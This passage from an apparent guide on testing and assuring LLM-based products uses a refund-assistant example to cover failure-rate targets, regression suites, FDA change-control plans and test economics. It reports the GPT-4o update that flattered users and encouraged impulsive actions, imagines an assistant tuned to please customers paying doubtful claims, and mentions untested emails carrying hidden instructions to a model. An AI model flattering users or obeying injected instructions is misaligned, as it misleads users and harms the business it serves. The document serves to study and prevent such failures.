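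The premise is therefore plausible, but the benefit of each further step up the scale is largely unproven. Most AI products have an advantage because the error rates they can tolerate are high enough to test. The shop required 300 clean cases before it let the assistant pay refunds, and those cases are the kind of direct evidence the National Research Council wanted.

The shop can also run tests faster than customers write. Butler and Finelli found that this can make even their extreme limit testable for a slow system. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. But somebody also has to check each answer, and for a language model that usually takes longer than producing it. To show an overpayment rate below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 cases with no overpayment. At five minutes each, the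 supervisor would spend 2,500 hours on the reference answers, well over a year of full-time work.

### Checks for models that learn from data

Code coverage is useful because programmers write separate instructions for separate situations, so an untested instruction indicates an untested situation. A language model has no separate instruction for a second refund. It produces every word by running much the same arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, which its developer set by training. Testing it on one email about a cracked kettle can therefore achieve almost full statement coverage without showing how the model handles any other email, such as one about a second refund. MC/DC fails too, because nobody has a list of the conditions on which the model's decision depends.

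Testing typical inputs isn't enough either. Nessler and colleagues warn that a learned model may handle three or four similar inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them. They compare such a model to a knife developed on apples, broccoli and watermelons that can't cut one particular variety of apple. Nobody would predict that failure from the shape of the blade, so the maker has to test the knife on produce picked at random from the kitchens where people will use it.

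Standards for machine learning therefore mostly replace coverage of the code with requirements for the data and the conditions of use. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that their data suit those requirements, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) version, called *learning assurance*, an applicant describes the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, keeps the test data separate, and verifies both the trained model and the software that runs it. In their joint work on machine learning in aircraft, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE likewise set requirements for the data and the trained model as well as the code. Many of these steps have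 no equivalent in the development of an ordinary flight computer.

Failure rates also matter more for learned components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a component needs a target failure rate, although existing safety standards set none for software. Developers can't expect to remove nearly all of the component's faults, but they have good methods for estimating how often the remaining faults will cause a failure. The paper proposes combining the target with a separate argument that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

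Their example is a car that must stop at stop signs. The component that detects the signs fails dangerously only when it misses one and gives no warning that it is unsure. Suppose this may happen at no more than 0.2% of signs, and the manufacturer wants 99.99% confidence that the component meets that limit. Tested on 100,000 random images of stop signs from German roads, the component passes if it fails this way on fewer than 149. A component exactly at the limit would average 200 such failures, and the threshold is lower to allow for luck.

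This reverses the usual order of a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues write that engineers in other fields take the likelihood of a failure as given and work out the risk. For a learned model, engineers should start with the acceptable risk and work out the failure rate that tests must confirm, as the shop did when it turned a tolerated loss of €45 a week into 300 test cases.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), numbered ISO/TS 24971-2, gives guidance on applying the established risk management process to medical devices that use machine learning. According to its abstract, it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, which are the products this comparison is about.

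The exclusion is hard to apply. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls it "conceptually leaky" because language models are also machine learning models under the guidance's own definition. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". The tool has only two possible outputs, and doctors can label the right one, so the hospital could test it like any other classifier. Yet the tool appears to fall outside the guidance because it uses a language model. NSF expects manufacturers of such hybrids to decide where the exclusion applies and justify their decision.

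Even for devices within its scope, the document helps more with identifying hazards than with measuring them. NSF praises the document's table of 15 kinds of hazard, which gives examples of how each could lead to harm and what might control it. But the document lists sample size, the reliability of human labels and the detection of changing data as concerns without developing a method for any of them, so a manufacturer could follow every clause and still not know how many patients to test.

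### When users change the purpose

Every scheme starts from a description of what the product is for. Kapusta and colleagues, in their framework for the US Defense Department, define assurance as justified confidence that a system will work "while operating within its defined scope". That limit is reasonable for a brake controller, which can't do anything else, but harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which answers whatever people ask.

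Kläs and colleagues show how much this matters. Let *t* be the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible, and *u* the share of uses outside the tested scope. Nobody has tested those uses, so the cautious assumption is that all of them fail. The overall failure rate is then at most

*t* × (1 − *u*) + *u*.

In the stop-sign example, the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. If one sign in 2,000 is outside the scope, *u* is 0.05%, and the tests have to show a miss rate of at most 0.15% instead of 0.2%. The component may then miss only about 105 of the same 100,000 images. If one sign in 500 is outside the scope, *u* alone is 0.2%, and no test result is good enough. Kläs and colleagues let *u* grow over time because roads and signs change after the tests.

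For the assistant that the shop's staff use to look up product details, *u* could be far larger. Suppose it answers 300 random product questions without an error, which limits its error rate to about 1%. Six months later, the supervisor reads 200 recent questions from the log and finds that 30 are about something else, such as customs duty, a customer's legal rights or the translation of a complaint. That makes *u* 15%, so the formula gives a limit of about 16%. Testing more product questions could never bring the limit below 15%.

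Assuming every untested answer is wrong is too harsh here, because language models handle many tasks that nobody tested them on. The shop's log has examples of the new questions, so the supervisor can grade the 30 answers. If three are wrong, those questions produce about 1.5 errors for every 100 uses. This measurement can replace the worst-case assumption, but it will go out of date when staff find the next use.

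New uses can also change how severe an error is. For example, an employee might ask whether a heater is safe in a bathroom, which a harm analysis written for routine product questions would not have covered. For a product like this, the team has to keep learning how people use it, because the description the team wrote at the start is only a guess.

### What carries over

Harm analysis should still come first, because it is the only way to decide which errors need 300 test cases and which need five. The MCAS case suggests that AI product teams should also test any assumption that a person will intervene, under the conditions that person would actually face. It also suggests that they should examine the whole product, since a component that is harmless alone can become dangerous in combination with others.

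Independent checking also carries over to AI, but at least one checker needs to examine the whole product, because checkers who each examine one part can all miss the same problem. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither examines whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by manipulating what its sensors receive. In the shop, a security specialist might test the login while the supervisor grades ordinary refunds, and nobody would try an email that contains hidden instructions to the model.

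The habit of tying each claim to its evidence may be the most useful of all, since it works for any mixture of code, models and people. JATR warned that as systems become more complex, compliance with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety. A written claim makes it easier to see what the rules have left out. For the shop, a page like this would be enough:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
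|---|---|---|
| No single refund is larger than the customer paid | Full MC/DC of the code that caps the amount | The order record contains the right price |
| Fewer than 1% of refunds are overpayments | About 300 fresh cases without one | Future emails resemble the sample |
| Staff catch most bad drafts | The supervisor's regrading of 100 approved drafts | Staff have as much time as they had in the pilot |

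Unlike with conventional software, the team cannot rely on code coverage to test the model or assume that one correct run means the model will always handle that case correctly. No standard yet lists the team's obligations for language-model products, so it has to calculate the number of test cases from a tolerable error rate, as the shop did. If it cannot test that many cases, it needs a safeguard outside the model, such as the shop's payment cap.

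## What to test again after a change

The shop let its assistant pay refunds after about 300 fresh cases produced no overpayments. That result applies to the prompt, model, documents and payment code tested, and to the emails customers were sending at the time. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

The team makes some of these changes itself, but others happen without it: the provider updates the model, a colleague edits the returns policy, or customers learn which complaints get paid. The team can't repeat every test after each change. The supervisor needed 25 hours to prepare the reference answers for those 300 cases, and if every reworded sentence required that much work, nobody would improve the prompt.

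### What each change affects

| Change | Test again | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All stored cases, including those for tasks the new wording doesn't mention | Tests of ordinary code, and of retrieval if the prompt doesn't affect the search |
| Model | Everything the model takes part in, including attacks and measured error rates | Tests of ordinary code, and the baseline from staff working unaided |
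| Documents | The reference answers first, then retrieval and the cases that depend on the changed text | Tests of tools and payment code |
| Tools or code | The code's own tests, the cases that use the tool, and a sample of the others | Tests of components that the change can't reach |
| Permissions | The harm analysis, the required number of cases, misuse, and safeguards such as payment limits | The accuracy of the model's decisions, if its instructions and tools stay the same |
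| Users and their requests | A fresh random sample of live sessions | Pass rates within each type of request, if the requests of that type are still similar |
| LLM judge | Its agreement with human labels | Results that people or code graded |

A change to the documents can make a test wrong without making it fail. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 45 days, a stored case in which a customer changes their mind on day 38 will still have "no refund" as its reference answer, so an assistant that applies the old policy will pass.

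Adding a tool can change how the model uses its other tools, because it reads the descriptions of all of them before choosing one. For example, adding a tool that looks up parcels may change how often the model checks for earlier refunds.

When the mix of requests changes, the team can sometimes reuse its old results. The overall pass rate of 87% in the earlier example assumed that discounted orders made up 10% of the mail. If a sale raises their share to 30%, and the pass rates stay at 60% for discounted orders and 90% for the rest, the overall rate falls to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%. The shop needs new test cases only if the sale also brings new kinds of discount.

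The shop can also reuse most of the work from the supervisor's 25 hours. The correct refund for each of the 300 emails doesn't depend on the assistant, so after a prompt change, code can compare the assistant's new amounts with the reference amounts overnight. The test stops being fair once the team uses those emails to improve the assistant, including by trying several prompts on them and keeping the best.

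### One prompt change with opposite effects

Even a small change to the prompt may justify rerunning every stored case. Commey tested how far the effects of such changes can spread, using three tasks with 30 cases each. In the first, the model had to extract data such as invoice totals and return them in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. In the second, it had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. The third tested whether it followed instructions about format and length, and refused when it should.

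Commey tested five versions of the prompt on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, models small enough to run on a desktop computer. The versions were a plain baseline, the baseline with a short reminder to follow instructions, the baseline with generic rules added at the end of the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance that told the model to keep to each task's format and sources. Commey graded every case with code, and a case passed only if it met every check.

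| Cases passed out of 30 | Baseline | Short reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Guidance that keeps the task's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

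A regression suite should report each task separately, because the total can hide losses on individual tasks. With the generic rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 18 more extraction cases and 17 fewer document cases, but its total only fell from 50 passes out of 90 to 48. A team that looked only at the total would have concluded that the rules made little difference. With the full system prompt, the total rose to 65, although the model passed ten fewer document cases than at the baseline.

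The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be explained by the choice of cases, since the 95% intervals, 70–95% and 17–48%, are far apart. Some smaller differences could easily be luck, such as Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 on documents under two of the prompts. Even if the new prompt broke three cases and fixed none, two equally good prompts would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time.

The gains in extraction are partly due to a weak baseline. Under the plain prompt, the models often put explanations or formatting marks around the data, which made the whole reply invalid. The document test checked only for citation marks and expected words, not whether the cited text supported the answer, so a true reply could fail.

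Commey also acknowledges that templates generated some of the cases, that each case ran only once per prompt, and that the same person wrote the tasks, prompts and checks. Larger models may react differently, and both models tested are far weaker than those most product teams now use. The experiment shows that an addition can help one task and damage another, which is reason enough to spend a few minutes of computer time running the full set, even though the results can't predict how a generic rule will affect the refund assistant.

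### Regression suites and tests of new ability

A regression suite consists of cases the product already passes. Anthropic expects the suite's pass rate to stay near 100%, so a drop suggests that something has broken. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate because they cover things the product can't do yet.

A combined score for old and new cases would hide changes in either group. If 40 old cases pass and 10 new ones fail, the score is 80%. If the next version fixes four of the new cases and breaks four of the old ones, the score is still 80%, although users have lost something that worked. Descript runs separate suites for quality and regression.

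Suppose the shop wants the assistant to assess photos of damaged goods. It collects 15 emails with photos to use as tests. The assistant passes three at first and 14 after several weeks of work. Once the feature is live and the team has finished improving it, Anthropic moves such tests into the regression suite to check that the assistant can still do the task.

One pass isn't enough to move a case. If the assistant gets an email right 80% of the time, it has about a one in three chance of passing five runs in a row and a one in nine chance of passing ten. A case that moves too early will keep causing false alarms.

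Even reliable test cases sometimes fail when nothing has broken. If each of 40 cases passes 98% of the time, at least one will fail in 55% of runs of the full set, even if the product hasn't changed. A rule that any failure blocks a release would therefore stop more than half of harmless changes. The team can instead run the failed case ten more times. A case with a true pass rate of 98% will fail two or more of those runs less than 2% of the time, so two failures are good evidence that something broke. Unacceptable outcomes need a stricter rule. A single overpayment in the 11 runs shows that the assistant can overpay, so the release should wait whether or not the fault is new.

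A test set is *saturated* when the product passes every solvable case. It still works as a regression suite but can't show improvement. Before writing harder cases, the team should look at the few existing ones that still fail. According to Anthropic, when a leading model never passes a case in many attempts, the usual cause is a mistake in the case or its grader. The team can find good harder cases in recent complaints and in traces of sessions where staff had to step in. If those contain only trivial faults, the team may not need harder cases.

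A test set is *stale* when it no longer matches the product's rules or its users. Commey recommends reviewing reference answers periodically and adding cases as people's use of the product changes. After revising the set, the team should give it a new version number and run the current product on it, because scores from the old set can't be compared with scores from the new one.

A team may also have fitted its prompt to the stored cases without noticing. Commey suggests checking for this by rewording the inputs without changing their meaning. If the assistant passes with the original email about the cracked kettle but fails when the customer writes "split down one side", the stored case has become too easy.

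Somebody has to do this maintenance. Anthropic found that the best arrangement was for a dedicated team to run the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the cases. For a business as small as the shop, one named person with an hour a week would probably be enough.

### When the model changes

A newer model can break a working product even if it scores higher on benchmarks. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept an older model running for this reason. The study's one example is an agent that suggests fixes to the engineers who maintain a company's online services. Interviews with 20 teams can't establish how often upgrades cause this problem.

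Teams that had trained a model further on their own data also had to repeat the training for each new version. This was one reason most of the interviewed teams used models as supplied.

Keeping the old model gives a team time to adapt, but the team then has to test two versions, and it can do this only while the old model remains available. Anthropic argues that teams with good tests can upgrade in days, while others need weeks. Anthropic sells models and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but the argument is sound, because good tests show which behaviours a team has to repair.

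Someone also has to read the failures, because a better model may fail an old test for a good reason. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen, and the grader marked it as a failure. A similar loophole could cost the refund shop money. If a new model finds that the shop's policy lets customers return used goods as "faulty", the shop has to decide whether to correct the test or the policy.

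Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Commey advises teams to specify an exact version where the provider allows it, and otherwise to run a few characteristic cases regularly to detect changes in behaviour. The same advice applies to an LLM judge. If scores fall after an update that affected both the product and the judge, the shop can have the updated judge grade last month's stored replies. Those replies haven't changed, so any large difference from their original scores must come from the judge.

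Commey also recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours before full release. That works for a busy service, but the shop gets only 400 emails a week. Two days of testing would cover between 6 and 11 emails, enough to reveal only a gross fault. The shop would learn more by running both versions on a few hundred stored emails and having the supervisor read the replies where the two versions' decisions differ.

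### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Rerunning every existing test is not enough if a change affects behaviour that no test covers. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, which none of the company's existing tests covered. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

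OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training makes a model more likely to give responses that score well on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

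OpenAI had tested the combined version before release. Its offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their more specific concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease and released the update.

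More test cases of the same kinds would not have helped, because even a thousand extra coding problems would not have measured flattery. A larger A/B test might have made matters worse by measuring more precisely how much users liked being agreed with, which would have strengthened the argument for release.

A test for sycophancy could have been quite small. Each prompt could describe a plainly bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, and a person could judge whether the model endorses it. If the old version endorsed 10% of such plans and the new one 40%, about 29 prompts per version would probably have revealed the difference. A rise from 10% to 15% would require about 680 prompts per version, so the number of prompts still matters when a test measures the right behavior. These rates are only illustrations, because OpenAI published none. A test of single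 prompts might also have missed sycophancy that develops over a long conversation.

OpenAI could have spotted the missing test before the release, because it had already written down the principle that the model broke. A team can look for such gaps by listing its rules and checking that each has at least one test case. The testers' unease was a second chance to find the problem. OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days while someone worked out what felt wrong and wrote 30 prompts to test for it.

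OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It said it would announce even minor updates, along with their known limitations. The following year, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on honesty and other tests, which is consistent with the first promise.

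The refund shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it adjusted the assistant to please customers, the assistant would probably learn to pay doubtful claims, and the more generous version would score higher in an A/B test of customer satisfaction. The shop's test cases where no refund is due are meant to catch this, but the team has to rerun them even when the satisfaction score has just gone up.

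### Agreeing on the retests in advance

OpenAI had to interpret its mixed evidence when the update was ready and users liked it. Makers of medical devices can settle such questions earlier. In the United States, they must normally get new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits AI badly because its makers want to retrain and improve it often. *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2022, lets a maker instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again.

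The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* specifies each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass criteria fixed beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

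Suppose a program finds fractures in X-rays, and its maker expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of fractures in 500 new images from that scanner, and to do no worse than the previous version on images from the old scanners. If the new version finds only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan, however much better it is in other ways. The FDA also wants the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from several sites.

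The FDA has also drafted guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. According to the draft, as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can test. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) adds that a plan with several changes should have a table linking each one to its part of the protocol. According to Clinical Pathways' *New Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), the maker should also explain how one change may affect another. OpenAI's update went wrong in how its changes affected one another, although each had looked good alone.

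An unregulated product has no application to avoid, but its team can still benefit from choosing the tests and pass marks before anyone is impatient to release. The shop's plan could fit on one page:

| Planned change | Tests | Release if |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions on tone | All stored cases, and the supervisor reads 20 replies | No decision or amount gets worse, and the supervisor prefers the new replies |
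| Update the returns policy | Corrected reference answers, then all stored cases and ten new ones about the changed rule | Every case about the changed rule passes, and no other case breaks |
| Move to a newer model | All stored cases three times, the attacks, and the 300 refund emails | There is no overpayment, and the supervisor accepts every decision that differs from the old model's |

Raising the €100 payment limit does not belong in this plan because it increases the possible harm. The manager has to decide again what loss is tolerable and how many cases that requires.

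The statute also covers makers who get some new devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The shop should likewise compare each new version with the one the manager originally approved, as well as with the current one. Otherwise, small losses can accumulate. If the shop accepts any version that is at most two points worse than the last, five updates could each pass and together lower the score by ten points.

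The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but the shop's team could quietly loosen its own, so someone outside the team should have to approve any amendment. A team still redesigning its prototype every week can't list "a few, specific" changes and would waste time trying. It is unclear how well such plans suit medical products built on language models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

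The plan also covers only changes that the maker intends. For other changes, the shop can add a list of events that trigger a test, such as a notice from the model's provider, an edit to the policy documents, or a month in which more than 5% of emails fit none of the types in its test set.

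## Choosing between more testing, tighter limits and closer monitoring

A team with spare time could test the product more, restrict what the product may do so that errors do less harm, or monitor live use more closely to find errors sooner. A retesting plan sets out which tests to run after a change, but it doesn't help the team choose among these options. When the harm is financial, the team can compare all three directly.

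The choice depends partly on how quickly the team can fix the faults it finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored a batch of recordings about every two weeks, but the firm changed the live product only three times in five months. It may have been short of engineers' time, or it may have bundled changes into a few releases. A team with a backlog of known faults will usually gain more from fixing them than from looking for new ones.

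### What a test is worth

Suppose a retailer much larger than the shop is about to let a similar assistant pay 50,000 refunds a month. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each refund the assistant handles saves $0.50 in labour, and each wrong one costs $30. The team thinks there is an 80% chance that the error rate is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 4%.

At 0.5%, each refund is worth 0.50 − 0.005 × 30 = $0.35 on average, or $17,500 a month in total. At 4%, each refund loses $0.70, or $35,000 a month. Releasing the assistant untested is therefore worth

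0.8 × 17,500 − 0.2 × 35,000 = $7,000 a month.

If the team knew the error rate, it would release only a good version, and the average would be 0.8 × $17,500 = $14,000. The difference of $7,000 is the *expected value of perfect information*, the most that any test could be worth. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this figure only as an upper limit and calculates the value of a particular planned experiment separately.

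Suppose the team tests 100 random cases and holds the assistant back if two or more fail. A version with an error rate of 0.5% would pass this test 91% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% would pass 8.7% of the time. The plan is worth

0.91 × 14,000 − 0.087 × 7,000 ≈ $12,100.

That is about $5,100 more than releasing without testing, or roughly ten times the test's $500 cost at $5 a case. Another 400 cases would cost $2,000 and add about $1,840, so they would not pay for themselves within the month.

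These are averages over all the results the first 100 cases could give. Once the team sees the actual result, further testing may be worth much more or much less than these averages.

| Failures in the first 100 cases | How often this happens | Chance that the error rate is 4% | Most that further testing could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0.7% | $240 |
| 1 | 26% | 5% | $1,900 |
| 2 | 9% | 32% | $11,300 |
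| 3 | 5% | 80% | $3,500 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 99% | $200 |

If exactly two cases fail, releasing the assistant and holding it back are almost equally good, so the team should pay for the other 400 cases. If none fail, it should stop testing. Testing in batches therefore costs less than committing to one large number of cases in advance. The team should still write down its rule for continuing, because people who keep testing until they like the result will eventually get a favorable one.

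The example covers one month because the retailer expects to know the true error rate from its accounts by then. A longer period or a costlier error changes the answer. The figures below leave out the cost of testing.

| Period and cost of a wrong refund | Best choice without a test | With 100 cases | With 500 cases | Gain from the last 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, $30 | Release: $7,000 | $12,100 | $13,970 | $1,840 |
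| One year, $30 | Release: $84,000 | $145,600 | $167,700 | $22,100 |
| One month, $60 | Hold back: $0 | $5,600 | $7,960 | $2,330 |
| One month, $120 | Hold back: $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If a bad version could go unnoticed for a year, the extra 400 test cases would be worth eleven times their cost. If a wrong refund costs $60, releasing the assistant untested loses an average of $11,000 a month, and the extra cases just cover their cost. At $120, even the better version loses money, so no test result could justify a release. The retailer would have to improve the assistant or restrict it.

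Srivastava gives another invented example of a test that can't change the decision. A pilot of a refund agent cost $140,000, and its information appeared to be worth $335,104. But the agent's risk rating ruled out the planned expansion whatever the pilot showed, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the agent's scope first.

The 20% chance of a bad version is a guess, and it is the least certain input in the retailer's calculation. If the chance were 5%, the first 100 cases would still be worth about $1,100, provided the team held the assistant back only after three or more failures. Under the original rule, those cases would be worth about $100, because the test would stop too many good versions. A team should try several values for a guess like this before relying on the result.

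### What a case costs

The retailer's $5 a case would pay for five minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour. Commey gives rough ranges from earlier research for the cost of grading 1,000 outputs, which work out to at least $1 per output for people and one to five cents for an LLM judge.

Simple labels can be much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, and GPT-5.2 did the same work for about $0.001 each. At the study's hourly rate, $0.083 pays for about 25 seconds of a person's work. Looking up an order, reading the refund policy and calculating an amount takes longer than that, so the figure is a poor guide to what an expert's label costs.

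An LLM judge also has a set-up cost. Checking one as Husain and Shankar advise takes at least 134 human labels, which would cost the retailer $670. A person should do the grading if the team has only 100 replies to grade in total, but if it grades 100 every night, the judge recovers its set-up cost on the second night. Husain and Shankar warn that judges also need weekly maintenance.

A team can also divide the grading between models and people. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends each item to the cheapest suitable labeller, which may be a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert. The method cut labelling costs by 78.5% on common benchmarks while keeping the error within a chosen limit. The saving on a product would depend on how many of its cases are easy.

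Running the product costs money too, especially if it is an agent that takes many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the fees for 242 agent runs on public benchmarks. The median run cost $22 for 50 customer-service tasks, or $0.44 a task, and $163 for 50 software-engineering tasks. Testing one agent on all the benchmarks cost about $800, and the most expensive single run cost $2,829. Most of these runs came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) report 21,730 task attempts costing about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

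For a refund assistant, grading costs more than the test runs. Running 300 cases at $0.44 each would cost $132, while preparing the reference answers for grading at $5 each would cost $1,500. For a coding agent, the runs often cost more than the grading, because ordinary programs can check the code. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a coding benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and that a development cycle may need dozens of passes.

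Published prices are only a rough guide, partly because model prices change. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs on one leaderboard differed from standard estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. A team can get a better estimate by running ten of its own cases and checking the bill.

Ndzomga also shows how to compare agents using fewer tasks. Running only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had passed cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and mostly preserved the agents' ranking, but it was much less reliable for predicting each agent's score on the full benchmark. A product team could use such a subset to choose between two versions, but not to estimate how often either one fails.

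Husain and Shankar's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025) reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of total development time in their own projects, a figure people often quote. Most of that time went into reading outputs and understanding failures, which other teams might record as debugging. Husain and Shankar also specialize in evaluation, so their projects probably needed more of it than most. The figure shows that reading outputs can take up much of a project, but it is no basis for setting a budget.

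### When to stop looking for new failures

The retailer's calculation assumed that the team knew what counted as a wrong refund. A team that is still discovering how its product fails needs a different stopping rule. Under the saturation rule, the team reads traces until they stop revealing new failure modes, but the rule doesn't set how many traces in a row without a new failure mode are enough.

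The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates the chance that the next trace will show a new failure mode. If *s* failure modes have each appeared exactly once in *n* random traces, that chance is about *s*/*n*. For example, if six modes have each appeared exactly once in 100 traces, the chance is about 6%.

Comparing each of the 100 traces with the other 99 shows why. Six traces show a failure mode that none of the others do, so a trace that arrives after many others shows a new one about six times in 100. A trace with two modes that appear nowhere else should count only once.

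The team can convert this estimate into reading time. At 6%, it would have to read about 17 more traces to find the next new mode, which takes only 10 to 25 minutes at the pace Husain and Shankar suggest. If only one mode has appeared exactly once in 300 traces, finding the next new mode would take about 300 more traces, or three to seven and a half hours. A team with a harmless product could reasonably stop at that point.

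*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using *s*/*n* to decide when to release software. The paper describes *s*/*n* as a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples of 25 reports and 43% of samples of 50, so a team that treated it as a safe limit would underestimate the risk almost half the time.

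Small samples give only a very weak mathematical guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formula by McAllester and Ortiz for the largest error the estimate could have at a given confidence level. For 100 traces and 95% confidence, that maximum is 52 percentage points, and reducing it to five would take more than 10,000 traces. The error is normally much smaller, but a team should still read "6%" as only "a few per cent".

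The estimate also requires a random sample of real use. Traces the team chose for variety during error analysis would distort the estimate, so the team should keep a separate random set.

Even a good estimate of the chance that the next trace will show a new failure doesn't measure how serious that failure would be. A fault that reveals one customer's address in every 10,000 sessions barely changes the estimate. The team has to look for such faults deliberately, even when its ordinary reading turns up few new ones.

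A team can also stop running some tests that no longer find failures. Husain and Shankar decide how often to run each test based on its cost, how often it still finds failures, and the harm it is meant to prevent. If an expensive LLM judge passes every case and the possible harm is moderate, they would run it perhaps every two weeks or retire it. They would keep a code check that always passes, because it costs almost nothing to run on every change. They would also keep an expensive judge that checks whether a legal assistant discloses confidential information, and run it before each release.

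They advise teams to provoke a supposed failure at least once before building a test for it. That is sensible when the test is an LLM judge that needs a hundred labels, but it would be a mistake for the shop's payment limit, which a few lines of code can check even though nobody has yet managed to break it.

### Limiting the product instead

The retailer could release an assistant that pays only the smaller half of its refunds, where a wrong one costs $8 on average. At an error rate of 0.5%, the assistant would earn 25,000 × (0.50 − 0.005 × 8) = $11,500 a month by handling these 25,000 refunds. At 4%, it would still earn $4,500. The restricted assistant is worth releasing at either rate, so the retailer doesn't need to test which rate is correct first.

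| Plan | Average monthly value after testing costs |
|---|---|
| Release everything untested | $7,000 |
| Release only small refunds, untested | $10,100 |
| Test 100 cases, then release everything or nothing | $11,600 |
| Test 100 cases, then release everything or only small refunds | $13,300 |

The last plan is the best because the team still earns something if the test fails. Restricting the product also lets a team start before it can afford to test. Handling small refunds earns money and provides real cases while the team prepares the test that would justify paying larger ones.

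Many teams seem to rely on limits of this kind. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take fewer than ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixty survey respondents answered this question, so the first figure represents about 41 agents. Research prototypes run for many more steps.

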